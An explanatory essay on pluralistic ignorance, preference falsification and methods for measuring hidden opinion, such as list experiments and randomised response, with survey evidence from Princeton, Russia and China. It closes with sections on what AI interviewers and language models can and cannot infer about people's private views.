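# Should AI assistants reveal what people privately think when public consensus is false?

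## How a public consensus can misreport what people think

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. It can arise when people hide views they believe are unpopular, or when a few loud members are mistaken for the whole group. AI assistants face this problem whenever a user asks what others really think. Suppose an employee writes that everyone on her team of twenty praises the company's new rule of four office days a week, and asks whether her colleagues actually like it. The assistant could accept the praise as sincere or suggest that some colleagues are pretending, and either answer could be wrong.

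A colleague's *private opinion* is what he thinks and would say if nobody could hold it against him. His *expressed opinion* is what he says or signals in front of others. A *second-order belief* is a belief about what other people believe, such as the employee's impression that her team likes the rule. For example, all twenty members might praise the rule in meetings while twelve of them, or 60%, privately dislike it. Asked what share of the team dislikes the rule, the members guess 20% on average. The *perception gap* is the share of people who hold a view minus the share that people think hold it, which here is 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points. The twelve form a *hidden majority*, which is a majority whose private view is generally mistaken for a minority view.

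The gap can be large even without a hidden majority. If only eight members (40%) disliked the rule and the average guess were 5%, the gap would still be 35 points, but the team would be right that most members like the rule. People underestimate the opposition in both versions, but the employee needs a different answer in each.

The phrase "false consensus" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that people are wrong about what others think, as this team is, or that people sincerely agree on something untrue. If all twenty believed that the rule had raised sales when sales had fallen, even a perfect survey of private opinion would only repeat the mistake. Revealing private opinion can correct errors about what people think, but it does much less for errors about the world, because a hidden majority can itself be mistaken. The twelve may dislike the rule because they think it has lowered output,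 and they may all have got that idea from the same colleague. If an assistant tells the employee that most of her team privately thinks the rule hurts output, she learns something about her team but could easily mistake it for a fact about output.

### From Allport to the Princeton drinking studies

The social psychologist Floyd Allport described the error in 1924 as an "illusion of universality". According to the review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), he thought it arose because social life depends on knowing what one's peers habitually feel and do, but people have to infer this from limited information that may mislead them. Allport and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in a 1931 book. Katz had surveyed college students and found that most White fraternity members privately had no objection to admitting racial minorities but thought they were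 in the minority, and they consistently voted to keep racial minorities out. Katz and Richard Schanck, another of Allport's students, later summed up the extreme case as "no one believes, but everyone believes that everyone else believes".

Such errors can arise when people judge a group by its most outspoken members. In the 1930s Schanck studied a small community that he called Elm Hollow, where a Baptist church leader, "Mrs. Salt", spoke up for strict views and was rarely contradicted. In interviews, church members told Schanck that other members' views were much closer to Mrs. Salt's than their own were, according to *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (Wardwell, 1999), a Princeton undergraduate thesis that reviews this literature. Researchers found a similar error in prisons, where both guards and inmates thought their peers were more hostile to the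 other side than those peers really were, partly because the hardliners appointed themselves spokesmen. The error can also make a group look more liberal than it is. In a 1972 study, students at Vassar College, which then had a strongly liberal reputation, overestimated how liberal their peers were.

A misleading consensus can also arise when people can all see one another, if everyone is hiding what they think. The usual example is a classroom after a baffling lecture, where nobody raises a hand and each student concludes that the others have understood. Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland tested this in the laboratory. They gave students, one at a time, an almost incomprehensible paper to prepare for a discussion, and said that anyone with really serious problems could come and find the experimenter. The students guessed that 37% of the other participants would ask for help, but none did. In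 a second experiment, students read the paper in groups of three to eight, and again nobody asked. Students who had the option of asking rated their own understanding lower, relative to the others', than students who weren't offered help. So the silence misled students when it looked like a choice, because each attributed their own silence to embarrassment and everyone else's to comprehension.

If the employee's impression comes from two enthusiasts who dominate her team's meetings, talking to more colleagues should correct it. But if all twenty are hiding what they think, more conversations will just give her more false testimony.

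The best-known evidence comes from four studies of attitudes to alcohol that Deborah Prentice and Miller published in 1993. At Princeton University, where drinking was central to social life, they asked students how comfortable they were with the drinking habits of Princeton students, and how comfortable the average undergraduate was. Students rated themselves as clearly less comfortable than the average student. If the sample represents the students, its own average is the comfort of the average student, so the higher estimate must be a collective mistake. The students also thought opinion was more uniform than it was, the illusion Allport had described.

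The first study left room for doubt because the question about others always came second and "the average student" is a vague figure, so in the second study Prentice and Miller varied the order and asked about friends. The difference remained. In the third, they followed second-year students from September to December, when, they reasoned, the students knew the local norm but had not yet settled their own habits. During that time the men's private attitudes moved toward the norm they had misjudged, and the women's did not. Wardwell adds that the women instead grew more alienated, but Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, attribute the alienation finding to a separate study, in which it held for both sexes.

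Prentice and Miller's fourth study looked at a new campus ban on beer kegs. Students thought the average student disliked the ban more than they themselves did. Prentice and Miller asked them how many signatures they would collect against it, how many hours they would spend discussing a protest, how many class reunions they expected to attend and how likely they were to donate to the university later. Students who felt out of step with the supposed majority were less willing to protest and showed more signs of alienation, even though the distance they felt from their peers was largely imaginary.

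The studies establish a difference in degree on a scale of comfort, but they do not by themselves show a majority that mistook itself for a minority. The third study also followed students without changing what they believed about their peers, so something else could have caused the change in the men. The comparison is between what people report about themselves and what they guess about others, so a student who shades his own answer to sound responsible will widen the gap without misjudging anybody. Researchers have reported inflated beliefs about peers' drinking since a Nordic study of 1963, and in many countries, but the full title of *Young people's overestimation of peer substance use* includes the question of whether the phenomenon is itself exaggerated.

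An older survey comes closer to showing a hidden majority. Schroeder and Prentice report that in 1986 Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz asked students which of five statements was nearest their own view of drinking, and which was nearest the general campus attitude. Almost two thirds chose a moderate statement for themselves, that an occasional "drunk" was acceptable if it did not interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60% chose one of those two as the campus attitude. Most students therefore failed to see the moderate majority. The figures don't include each student's estimate of how much of the campus was permissive, so they can't be used to calculate a perception gap.

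### Why people say what they do not think

None of this explains why twelve people who dislike a rule would praise it. The economist Timur Kuran calls such praise *preference falsification*, which means expressing a preference one does not hold because of perceived social pressure. His 1995 book, as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, describes a person's private preference as the one they would express "in the absence of social pressures". Kuran's earlier paper *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) gives a more practical test, which is how the person would vote in a secret ballot.

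That paper treats the decision to speak or dissemble as a trade-off. Let *x* be a person's private preference and *y* the one he expresses, both on a scale from 0 to 1. He chooses *y* to make the following sum as large as possible:

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is reputational utility, the benefit of being seen to hold *y*. N is the satisfaction of integrity, which shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. In an invented example, 0 is full support for the office rule and 1 is full opposition. Praising the rule (*y* = 0) earns 9 points of reputation, criticising it (*y* = 1) earns 2, and integrity is worth 10 points minus 10 times the distance between *x* and *y*. A colleague at 0.8 gets 9 + 2 = 11 from praising the rule and 2 + 8 = 10 from criticising it, so he praises it. A colleague at 0.9 gets 10 from praise and 11 from criticism, so he criticises it. With these payoffs, a team with nobody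 above 0.8 would praise the rule unanimously, even if every member stood at 0.7. In teams where someone does speak out, only those with the strongest objections do so, and the moderate objectors, who are the majority, never hear their own view expressed.

In Kuran's model, openly supporting a side helps a person's reputation more when more people already openly support it, so small events can set off cascades of dissent. He devised the model to explain why revolutions such as Iran's in 1979 surprised even their leaders.

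The sum leaves out any benefit from the outcome itself because, Kuran argues, one person among very many barely affects what society decides. This is plausible for a country but much less so for a team of twenty. Rasmusen (1996) points out in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* that a speech or a vote may well be decisive in small groups, and that someone who wants to sway the result may exaggerate his position as well as conceal it. A colleague who wants the rule softened might complain about it more strongly than he feels. People in a small group may therefore dislike a rule either more or less than they say.

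Rasmusen also considers people who conform because they trust the judgement of others more than their own, like diners in a Korean restaurant who let one person choose the dishes. A colleague who praises the rule because he assumes the others have thought it through isn't falsifying anything, but to an observer his praise looks the same as that of the man at 0.8.

Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance can each occur without the other. If everybody applauds the director's speeches and everybody knows that nobody means it, people are falsifying their preferences, but nobody is wrong about what the others think. People can also misread a group in which hardly anyone is hiding their views. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes a 1972 study of schoolteachers, few of whom favoured strict control of pupils, though most believed that most of their peers did. One explanation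 in the review is that people in visible roles tend to voice the values of the role, sincerely enough, without comparing them with what they would say at home. An assistant that told the employee her colleagues were lying would be guessing at their motives as well as their opinions.

Kuran's model also assumes that private preferences are fixed, and the results for men in the third Princeton study don't fit that assumption well. If people gradually adopt the view that they wrongly ascribe to everyone else, the false impression becomes true, and earlier findings about their private opinions become outdated. The employee's colleagues may have disliked the rule in March but, after hearing each other praise it for six months, like it well enough by September.

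### Overestimating agreement with oneself

The people described so far wrongly think that others disagree with them. Psychologists have also documented the opposite tendency, called the *false consensus effect*, which is different from both meanings of "false consensus" above. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) showed that people see their own choices as relatively common and the alternatives as relatively rare. This tendency matters when deciding how far to trust a user who suspects a hidden majority.

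In one study, Ross and colleagues asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Sixty percent agreed. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of students would do so, while those who refused estimated 33%. The first group was almost exactly right, which shows why Ross and colleagues insisted on the word "relatively". The effect is a difference between the guesses of people who choose differently, and it does not imply that both groups overestimate how many people would choose as they did. In a questionnaire study, they asked students to imagine that a supermarket had filmed them praising the shop and wanted to use the film in a commercial. Two thirds said they would sign the release. Signers guessed that 76% of their peers would sign and refusers guessed 57%, so each group overestimated its own share by nine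 or ten points.

The finding has held up. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, cite a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests from 23 studies, which found a moderate effect. They also cite a 2024 study which found that even lobbyists and journalists, who might be expected to know better, had impressions of public opinion that followed their own views.

A group can show pluralistic ignorance and the false consensus effect at once, because the first is a difference between the true figure and the average guess, while the second is a correlation between people's guesses and their own positions. In the team example, if the twelve who dislike the rule guess that 30% of the team dislikes it, and the eight who like it guess 5%, the average guess is still 20%, against a true 60%. Everyone underestimates how many people dislike the rule, but those who dislike it underestimate by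 less.

*Misperceptions About Others* (Yang and Bursztyn, 2022) pooled field evidence on 434 measured perceptions, with over a million observations. It found that misperceptions were widespread, asymmetric and much larger when people judged members of a group other than their own. The working-paper version (Bursztyn and Yang, 2021) adds that misperceptions correlate positively with people's own attitudes. An employee who dislikes a rule is therefore more likely than a colleague who likes it to suspect that the rest of the team secretly dislikes it too, whatever the team actually thinks. Her suspicion may be correct, but it is weak evidence of the team's views.

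### One person, one team, one country

The employee could have asked a narrower or a broader question, and these questions differ enough that an assistant should treat them separately.

The first case is a named colleague, the man who praised the rule most warmly on Tuesday. Whether he means it is a question about one person, so there is no share to estimate and no perception gap, and pluralistic ignorance is by definition a property of groups. The assistant would learn little about him even from a perfect figure for the team. If it knew only that twelve of the twenty dislike the rule, a guess that he is one of them would have a 40% chance of being wrong, and he would bear the consequences whether or not it was right.

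The question about the team can be answered with a number, but the team has only twenty members, so saying "nearly all of them dislike it" comes close to making a claim about each of them by name. Probably nobody has polled the team in private. The assistant has only the employee's account, which is influenced by her own opinion, and its general knowledge of groups.

Survey researchers can study whether office workers across a whole country like such rules. They can draw a proper sample, promise anonymity and use methods such as the list experiment, which estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without identifying who holds it. A national percentage exposes no one, but it is a poor guide to what one team thinks. The White fraternity members underestimated how open their peers were, while the Vassar students overestimated how liberal theirs were, so even the direction of the error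 depends on the group and on which members are most vocal. If 60% of a country's office workers turned out to dislike attendance rules, the employee would have a reason to doubt the unanimity in her meetings, but she still wouldn't know how many of her twenty colleagues dislike the rules.

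## How researchers measure opinions people hide

A survey can find a hidden majority only if people tell the researcher something they don't tell their colleagues. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that respondents misreport their views when four conditions all hold. They have somebody in mind as they answer, think this person could learn or guess what they said, think this person prefers a particular answer, and expect bad consequences if they don't give it. This could be the interviewer, a husband within earshot, an employer or the state, or even the respondent himself, if he would rather not admit the view at all. Blair and colleagues call the resulting error *sensitivity bias*, defined as the share of people who profess a view when asked directly minus the share who hold it.

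### Anonymous polls

The simplest method is to let people answer in private. Researchers put questionnaires online, hand out secret ballots, or play recorded questions through headphones. These methods don't reduce statistical precision, and Blair and colleagues think they may be the best choice when respondents mainly worry about the interviewer or bystanders. They help less when respondents worry about who might see the data later. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that worker IDs on Amazon's online labour market looked anonymous but could reveal who the workers were, and that a five-digit postcode, a gender and a date of birth can single out 87% of the US population. Similarly, an "anonymous" staff survey that asks for an employee's department and years of service could reveal who she is.

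Where records exist, researchers can check how much people misreport. In the first American National Election Study, in 1952, 74% of respondents said they had voted, while official turnout was 63%. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a study of Ugandan businesses in which about 85% of tax evaders did not admit evading taxes. Nobody keeps a record of private opinions, so researchers who suspect that people are hiding a view usually compare answers to a direct question with answers from a method that conceals each person's answer even from the researcher.

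### The list experiment

Political scientists mostly use the list experiment for this. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, wanted to know whether Russians who told pollsters that they supported Vladimir Putin meant it. In January 2015 they split a nationally representative sample of about 1,600 people at random into two groups. One group saw the names of three politicians, and the other saw the same three names plus Putin's. Everyone reported how many of the politicians they supported, but not which ones. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), the same researchers give the averages as 1.11 for the short list and 1.92 for the long one. Chance alone decided who saw which list, so the two groups should like the first three politicians about equally, and the difference should be due to Putin:

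1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81

That puts his support at 81%. When asked directly, 86% said they supported him, and the five-point difference could easily be chance.

A respondent who sees the long list and answers "two" reveals little, but one who answers "none" reveals that he doesn't support Putin, and one who answers "four" reveals that he does. Researchers therefore look for sets of items that few people will accept or reject in full, which was hard in Russia because many people seemed to support no politician except perhaps Putin. In an earlier memo with the same title, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2015) worked out the worst case. About a third of those who saw the long lists said they supported exactly one politician. If all of them really supported nobody and were afraid to answer "none", Putin's true support would be only 44% to 47%. The researchers considered this implausible, since it would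 mean that nobody in the sample supported Putin alone.

The concealment also makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose 2,000 people take part, 1,000 in each group, and the numbers they report have a variance of 1. The standard error of the difference between the group averages is √(1/1000 + 1/1000) = 0.045, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.045, or about 9 percentage points either way. For a direct question to the same 2,000 people, with opinion evenly split, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2000) = 0.011 and the margin is about 2 points. Using averages from real list experiments, Blair and colleagues calculate that a researcher would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. Better designs help somewhat. For example, the variance roughly halves if everyone answers two different lists, only one of which includes the sensitive item. But no design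 would make a list experiment useful for the employee's team of twenty, where the margin with two separate groups would be more than 80 points either way.

### Randomised response

Stanley Warner proposed an older method in 1965, in which the respondent adds the noise himself. He spins a spinner that the interviewer can't see. With probability *p* it tells him to respond to the sensitive statement, such as "I dislike the office rule", and otherwise to its opposite, "I do not dislike the office rule". He says only "yes" or "no". If π is the share of people who dislike the rule, the share λ who say "yes" is

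λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

The first term counts people who dislike the rule and got the first statement, and the second counts people who don't dislike it and got its opposite. Collecting the terms in π gives λ = (2p − 1)π + (1 − p), and so

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If *p* is 0.75 and 55% of office workers say "yes", then π = (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.6, and 60% dislike the rule.

Moving *p* closer to 0.5 gives respondents more privacy but makes the estimate less precise. At *p* = 0.5, a "yes" reveals nothing about the respondent's opinion, and the formula divides by zero. With 2,000 respondents and the same 60%, the margin of error is about 4 points at *p* = 0.75 and about 11 points at *p* = 0.6. A manager who saw an individual "yes" would still learn something at either setting, because 82% of the people who say "yes" at *p* = 0.75 really do dislike the rule, as do 69% at *p* = 0.6.

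List experiments and randomised response both rely on people understanding odd instructions and following them. Someone who likes the rule may balk at saying "yes" just because a spinner landed on the other statement. Bursztyn and colleagues looked at studies that checked answers against individual records, and found that the two methods sometimes fail to make answers more accurate. The complexity can confuse people, and the elaborate precautions can make a question seem more dangerous.

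### Support for Putin and for the war in Ukraine

The 2015 results suggested that Putin's popularity was mostly genuine. Frye and colleagues also ran a placebo test, in which they replaced Putin with Fidel Castro on a list of foreign leaders, assuming that Russians had no reason to lie about Castro. When asked directly, 60% of respondents said they supported Castro, but the list experiment put his support at 51%. Fear therefore didn't explain the nine-point gap. Researchers call this *artificial deflation*, a tendency to undercount items when the list is longer.

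The problem was worse when Frye and colleagues repeated the work. In 2020 and 2021, Putin's support was 9 to 23 points lower in the lists than in answers to the direct question. But support was also lower in the lists for Castro (34%, down from 56%), the long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev (39%, down from 61%) and the Communist politician Pavel Grudinin (18%, down from 30%). The two methods gave similar figures for Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the state had just arrested. If the gaps measured only preference falsification, Russians would have been faking support for Brezhnev while speaking freely about Navalny, which seems unlikely. In June 2022, four months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin's support was 84% by the direct question and 63% by the list, but the list figure for Castro was also 14 points lower than the direct one. Frye and colleagues tentatively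 conclude that Putin is about as popular as the polls suggest.

Support for the war itself may be different. *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (Chapkovski and Schaub, 2022) reports an April 2022 survey of 3,000 Russians on an online work platform. When asked directly, 68% supported "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine", but a list experiment put support at 53%. In the journal version, *Solid support or secret dissent?* (2022), the figures are 71% and 61%. Gaps of 10 or 15 points are about what Frye and colleagues found for people nobody fears, so they could be due to deflation, the tendency to undercount when lists are longer. But in the first survey, support dropped from 66% to 46% among the more risk-averse half of respondents, while the method made little difference among the others. Deflation alone should have lowered support in both groups.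 Fear or conformity therefore probably explains part of the gap, although the estimates are noisy, especially for each half of the sample.

Neither version of the study found a hidden majority against the war. The sample was younger, more urban and better educated than Russia as a whole, and most respondents still supported the war when nobody could identify which of them did. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found 72% support with a direct question in February 2026, according to Russia Matters' *Levada Poll Shows Rising Support for Peace Talks, But Devil In Details* (2026). Even if the larger gap from 2022 still applied, 57% would privately support the war.

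### Support for the Chinese Communist Party

The largest gaps come from China. In June and November 2020, researchers surveyed about 2,000 people online each time, with quotas to match the census. In June, 94% said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, but the list experiments put the figure between 65% and 70%. Agreement that China's system of government is best was over 85% when people were asked directly and just over 50% in the list experiments. *Making the List*, a later study of political trust in China, reports that an earlier list experiment, part of a face-to-face survey in 2012–13, raised the estimate of distrust by only 4 points. Face-to-face interviews may have weakened the protection that the list gives, because interviewers have reported that some respondents count the items on their fingers.

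The list items in the online surveys were statements that could apply to anyone. When Frye and colleagues tried lists of statements in Russia in 2022, they got even more deflation, with Castro's support falling by 31 points. Deflation on that scale could account for the whole drop in support for Xi. But deflation lowers list estimates, so it can't explain another Chinese result, in which the list estimate was higher. Only 8% of the people who said they wouldn't join a protest gave fear of the consequences as their reason, but the estimate from the list experiment was that fear kept nearly 40% of all respondents from protesting.

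Careless answers can pull the estimates toward 50%. Someone who picks a number at random averages 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four, which adds half a supporter to the estimate whatever he thinks. Random answers therefore lower high figures and raise low ones, which matches the pattern in the Chinese surveys. But more than half the respondents would have had to answer at random to turn 94% into 70%. The surveys are decent evidence that many Chinese citizens hide a fear of repression, but much weaker evidence of how many privately support the party.

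### How large the bias usually is

Blair and colleagues collected every list experiment they could find up to the end of 2017 and compared 264 of them, from 92 papers, with direct questions on the same subjects. A positive number in the table means that more people reported the view or behaviour when asked directly than the list experiment found, and a negative number means that fewer did.

| Subject | Direct answer minus list estimate, in points (95% interval) | Experiments |
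|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | +14 (+7 to +21) | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | −8 (−16 to 0) | 13 |
| Selling one's vote | −8 (−13 to −4) | 19 |
| Having voted | +7 (−1 to +14) | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | +4 (−2 to +9) | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | −1 (−7 to +4) | 12 |

Biases were typically under 10 percentage points. Blair and colleagues were surprised to find almost no bias in answers about prejudice, because most researchers had expected people to hide their views. Small changes in a question can matter more than its subject. In Kenya, people were about as likely to admit taking money from politicians when asked directly as in a list experiment, but they were less likely to admit directly that the money had influenced their vote.

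The figure for opposition to authoritarian regimes is in one respect more convincing than the larger figure for support, because deflation makes list estimates too low. This would exaggerate false support for a regime and understate hidden opposition. An average near zero can also hide biases that cancel out. Democrats and Republicans, for instance, may each feel pressure from their own side to give opposite answers about whether an American election was stolen.

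Many of the experiments were too small. According to *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment on 1,000 people gets closer to the truth than a direct question only if the bias in direct answers exceeds 5.6 points. By this standard, a direct question would probably have done better in 98 of the 264 cases. Blair and colleagues cautiously interpret the data as ruling out average biases of 10 or 15 points on most subjects, but not smaller ones.

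A bias of 10 points can hide a majority by making 55% look like 45%. But if a well-run anonymous poll finds that 20% of a country's office workers dislike attendance rules, it is very unlikely that most office workers there privately dislike them, because the poll would have to be off by more than 30 points.

Even when sensitivity bias is small, people may hide their opinions from each other, because they can be frank on a survey form and silent at work. Sensitivity bias is the difference between what people tell a pollster and what they think, whereas the employee's problem is the difference between what her colleagues say in meetings and what they think. A list experiment alone can't measure a perception gap, because researchers also have to ask people to guess what the others think, as the Princeton drinking studies did with ordinary questionnaires.

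### When everyone really does agree

The four conditions that Blair and colleagues set out also explain why unanimous praise is sometimes sincere. The employee's colleagues have little reason to pretend if their manager doesn't care what people think of the office rule or can't punish critics. They may also have chosen the job because they like working in an office.

People can sincerely hold a view that somebody else has manufactured. Frye and colleagues note in the 2015 memo that pro-Kremlin media may have shaped the opinions that Russians honestly reported. Chapkovski and Schaub found that 87% of people who got most of their news from television said they supported the war when asked directly, but the list experiment showed no more support among them than among other people. This suggests that some of them had learned from television what to say without changing what they thought. If television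 had changed their minds, their direct and secret answers would have agreed, and no survey method could have distinguished their support from support formed in any other way.

A list experiment that finds no gap between its estimate and people's direct answers is only weak evidence that they are answering sincerely, because of the margins of error. In a group of twenty, it's easier to collect folded slips in a box. This gives an exact count if everyone believes nobody will recognise their handwriting.

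### Whether people tell an AI more

An AI interviewer could combine the privacy of a form with the follow-up questions of a conversation. No human interviewer would hear the answers, but whoever stores the transcript could still read them. This would probably help people who are embarrassed by their opinions, but do little for those who fear their employer or the state.

Some evidence suggests that people feel less judged by an AI interviewer than by a human one. Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, had an AI interview 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election, and some of those who preferred the AI said they did so because it was non-judgmental. Half of the respondents would choose an AI for a similar interview and about 15% a human, according to Fast Company Middle East. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least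 as comfortable discussing subjects such as crime and personal finances with an AI as with a person. A much smaller study, *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), found that 5 of 15 participants felt freer to share because nobody was watching them. The absence of a person also led some to give shallower answers, because they felt no obligation to a machine.

People also wrote more in Geiecke and Jaravel's interviews about what gives life meaning, using 142% more words than people who filled in open text boxes. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,800 people within a web survey and found that chatbots drew more detailed answers, though respondents liked the experience slightly less. The chatbots also classified answers during the survey, and respondents showed some tendency to agree with the classifications.

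None of this shows that people are more honest with an AI. Follow-up questions lengthen almost anyone's answers, and a respondent can be comfortable and still lie. A direct test would randomly assign people to an AI, a human or a form, ask about something they might want to hide, and check their answers against records, as in the tax study in Uganda. That wouldn't settle whether people are more honest about their opinions, but it would be better evidence than a comfort rating.

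Getting people to say more can also cause problems. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment with 2,243 American adults in which AI interviews produced richer answers on immigration and tariffs but also slightly more polarised views. If the questions change people's opinions, the interview no longer measures what they thought beforehand. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a study of 188 people in chatbot interviews on a sensitive topic, found that they tended to overshare. Letting them edit the transcript afterwards with an AI's help reduced the personal information they disclosed without making the data worse.

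Anthropic's interview study of about 81,000 users of its Claude models is far larger than any of these. It can show what many users are willing to tell an AI about their hopes and worries, and which of these come up most often. It can't show what the public thinks, because everyone interviewed already used Claude and agreed to take part. A random sample of the public that size would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, but no sample size makes up for the absence of people who avoid AI or distrust the company. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether users told the AI more than they would have told a person or a form, and anyone who wanted to hide a view from Anthropic had good reason not to mention it to Claude. Still, the answers came from real people who had agreed to be interviewed, unlike synthetic samples, where a model makes up the answers,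 or opinions mined from ordinary chats.

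## What an AI model can know about private opinion

An assistant that answers the employee has not interviewed her colleagues. Most of what it can say about people like them comes from its training data, which is text that people wrote. People who keep an opinion to themselves mostly don't write it down, so the training data records expressed opinion much better than private opinion.

Suppose that 70% of a country's office workers privately oppose attendance rules and 30% support them. Opponents worry that their employers will see what they post, so only 5% of them write about the rules online, whereas 40% of supporters do. Assume that everyone who writes is sincere and writes one post. Among 1,000 workers, 700 × 0.05 = 35 opponents and 300 × 0.40 = 120 supporters write something, so the share of posts that oppose the rules is

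35 / (35 + 120) = 0.23

A model that perfectly reproduced the balance of this text would put opposition at 23%, so the hidden majority would look like a small minority. Collecting more text wouldn't help, because a million workers would write 35,000 opposing posts and 120,000 supporting ones, and the opposing share would still be 23%.

If π is the share of workers who oppose the rules, *a* is the share of opponents who write and *b* is the share of supporters who write, then

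opposing posts / supporting posts = π / (1 − π) × a / b

In the example, this is 70/30 × 5/40 = 0.29, or 29 opposing posts for every 100 supporting ones, so 23% of posts oppose the rules. Anyone who knew that supporters were eight times as likely to write could calculate that 70% of workers opposed the rules. But the posts don't reveal *a* / *b*, because they don't show how many people on each side stayed silent. Opposing posts would also make up 23% of the total if 23% of workers opposed the rules and both sides wrote equally often, or if 13% opposed them and wrote twice as often as supporters.

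Preference falsification increases the error. If another 10% of the opponents post praise they don't mean, they add 70 favorable posts to the supporters' 120, and the share of opposing posts falls to 35 / 225, or 16%.

Training data includes pseudonymous posts, memoirs by people who no longer fear their old boss, and research on how people hide their opinions. A model can learn from these that employees rarely criticise their managers under their own names, so opposition to a workplace rule may be more common than it appears online. The model still can't tell how much more common it is. Opposition may even be less common than it appears, because on some subjects the people with complaints write the most.

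### Retrieved, remembered and inferred answers

An assistant might tell the employee that about 60% of office workers dislike attendance rules. It could have taken this figure from a *retrieved survey*, a poll it found by searching the web. The employee can then check the poll's date, wording and sample, although the figure still carries any sensitivity bias in the original answers.

The figure could also come from a *remembered survey* in the model's training data. It may be correct, but it may also be years old or a blend of several polls, and the employee has no source to check. Or the figure could be the model's own *inference*, an estimate based on patterns in what similar people have said about similar questions. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes AI-generated survey answers as "predictions, not measurements", and the same is true of any inferred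 percentage. The wording of an answer may not reveal where the figure came from.

An assistant can retrieve a sound national survey, but once it applies the result to the employee's twenty colleagues it is making an inference.

Even researchers have trouble telling whether a model's answer comes from a survey in its training data or from inference. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, had GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, predict answers to 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. The model's training data runs to October 2023, seven months after the survey came out. Gong and colleagues think the data probably didn't include the group breakdowns they tested, but they can't rule it out because OpenAI doesn't disclose the model's training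 data.

They also compared two ways of asking. In one, the model played a member of a group, such as conservative white women, and answered each question twenty times. In the other, it estimated what percentage of the group would choose each answer. The estimates were closer to the real distribution in 77% of 1,680 comparisons, while the role-played answers were far too uniform. So if the employee asks an assistant to play her twenty colleagues and count the votes, she is likely to see more agreement than the team really has. Asking for a percentage should work better, but the result is still an estimate for a type of person rather than a count of her colleagues' views.

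### Predicting what people think others believe

There is some evidence that models can infer perception gaps. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) used a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, conducted in 2021 and 2022. Respondents said whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and guessed what share of other people in their country would. In the average country, the share who said they would give was 28.7 percentage points higher than the average guess.

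Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models to predict the average guess in each country. Some prompts contained only the country's name, and others also included statistics such as income, education, temperature or the real share of people willing to give. The errors below are averages across countries, in percentage points.

| Model | Error with the country's name only | Error with the real share of willing people added | Predicted average gap with all the statistics (survey: 28.7) |
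|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 27.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.2 |

Real opinion data helped Claude and Llama predict what people believed about others' opinions, but it made GPT-4o mini's and Gemini's predictions worse. Those beliefs can be wrong, as in Argentina, where about 62% of people were willing to give but the average guess of that share was only about 38%. GPT-4o mini and Gemini gave the real figures too much weight, so their predictions of what people believed were too close to the truth. Someone who has just read a poll can make the same mistake by forgetting that others haven't read it.

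All these errors concern second-order beliefs, not private opinion. Powdthavee and Geiger calculated the perception gaps in the last column by subtracting each predicted guess from the survey's share of people willing to give money. A model that had to find a hidden majority by itself would need to estimate both numbers, and the employee's question is mainly about the one that the survey supplied. The survey itself recorded only what people said, and some may have said they would give money because it sounded good.

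With the full set of statistics, Claude's average error on test countries was 4.6 points, compared with 4.8 for an ordinary regression fitted to the other countries. So the model had little advantage where good statistics and survey data already existed. It was more useful for making estimates from a country's name alone, which it could do to within about 8 points.

It isn't clear how much of that came from memory, because the survey's results appeared in early 2024, before the reported training cutoffs of three of the four models. When Powdthavee and Geiger swapped the names of rich and poor countries but kept the statistics, the errors hardly changed, which suggests that the models were using the statistics in the prompt. When they replaced the willingness figures with false ones, the errors rose by between 1.6 and 5.3 points for Llama, Gemini and GPT-4o mini. Claude, the most accurate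 model, showed the weakest sign of relying on those figures, as its error rose by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. Powdthavee and Geiger interpret the overall pattern as inference, though they don't rule out memory. The swaps also don't show how the models made predictions from a country's name alone, because that condition included no statistics.

All four models made larger errors in countries with lower incomes and fewer internet users, probably because the training data contains less text from those countries. This makes them less useful where polls are scarce and estimates would help most. The results also varied by question. On 24 perception gaps about American climate policies, Llama's average error was 3.7 points, Claude's was 8.3 and GPT-4o mini's was 17.0, while Gemini gave no predictions.

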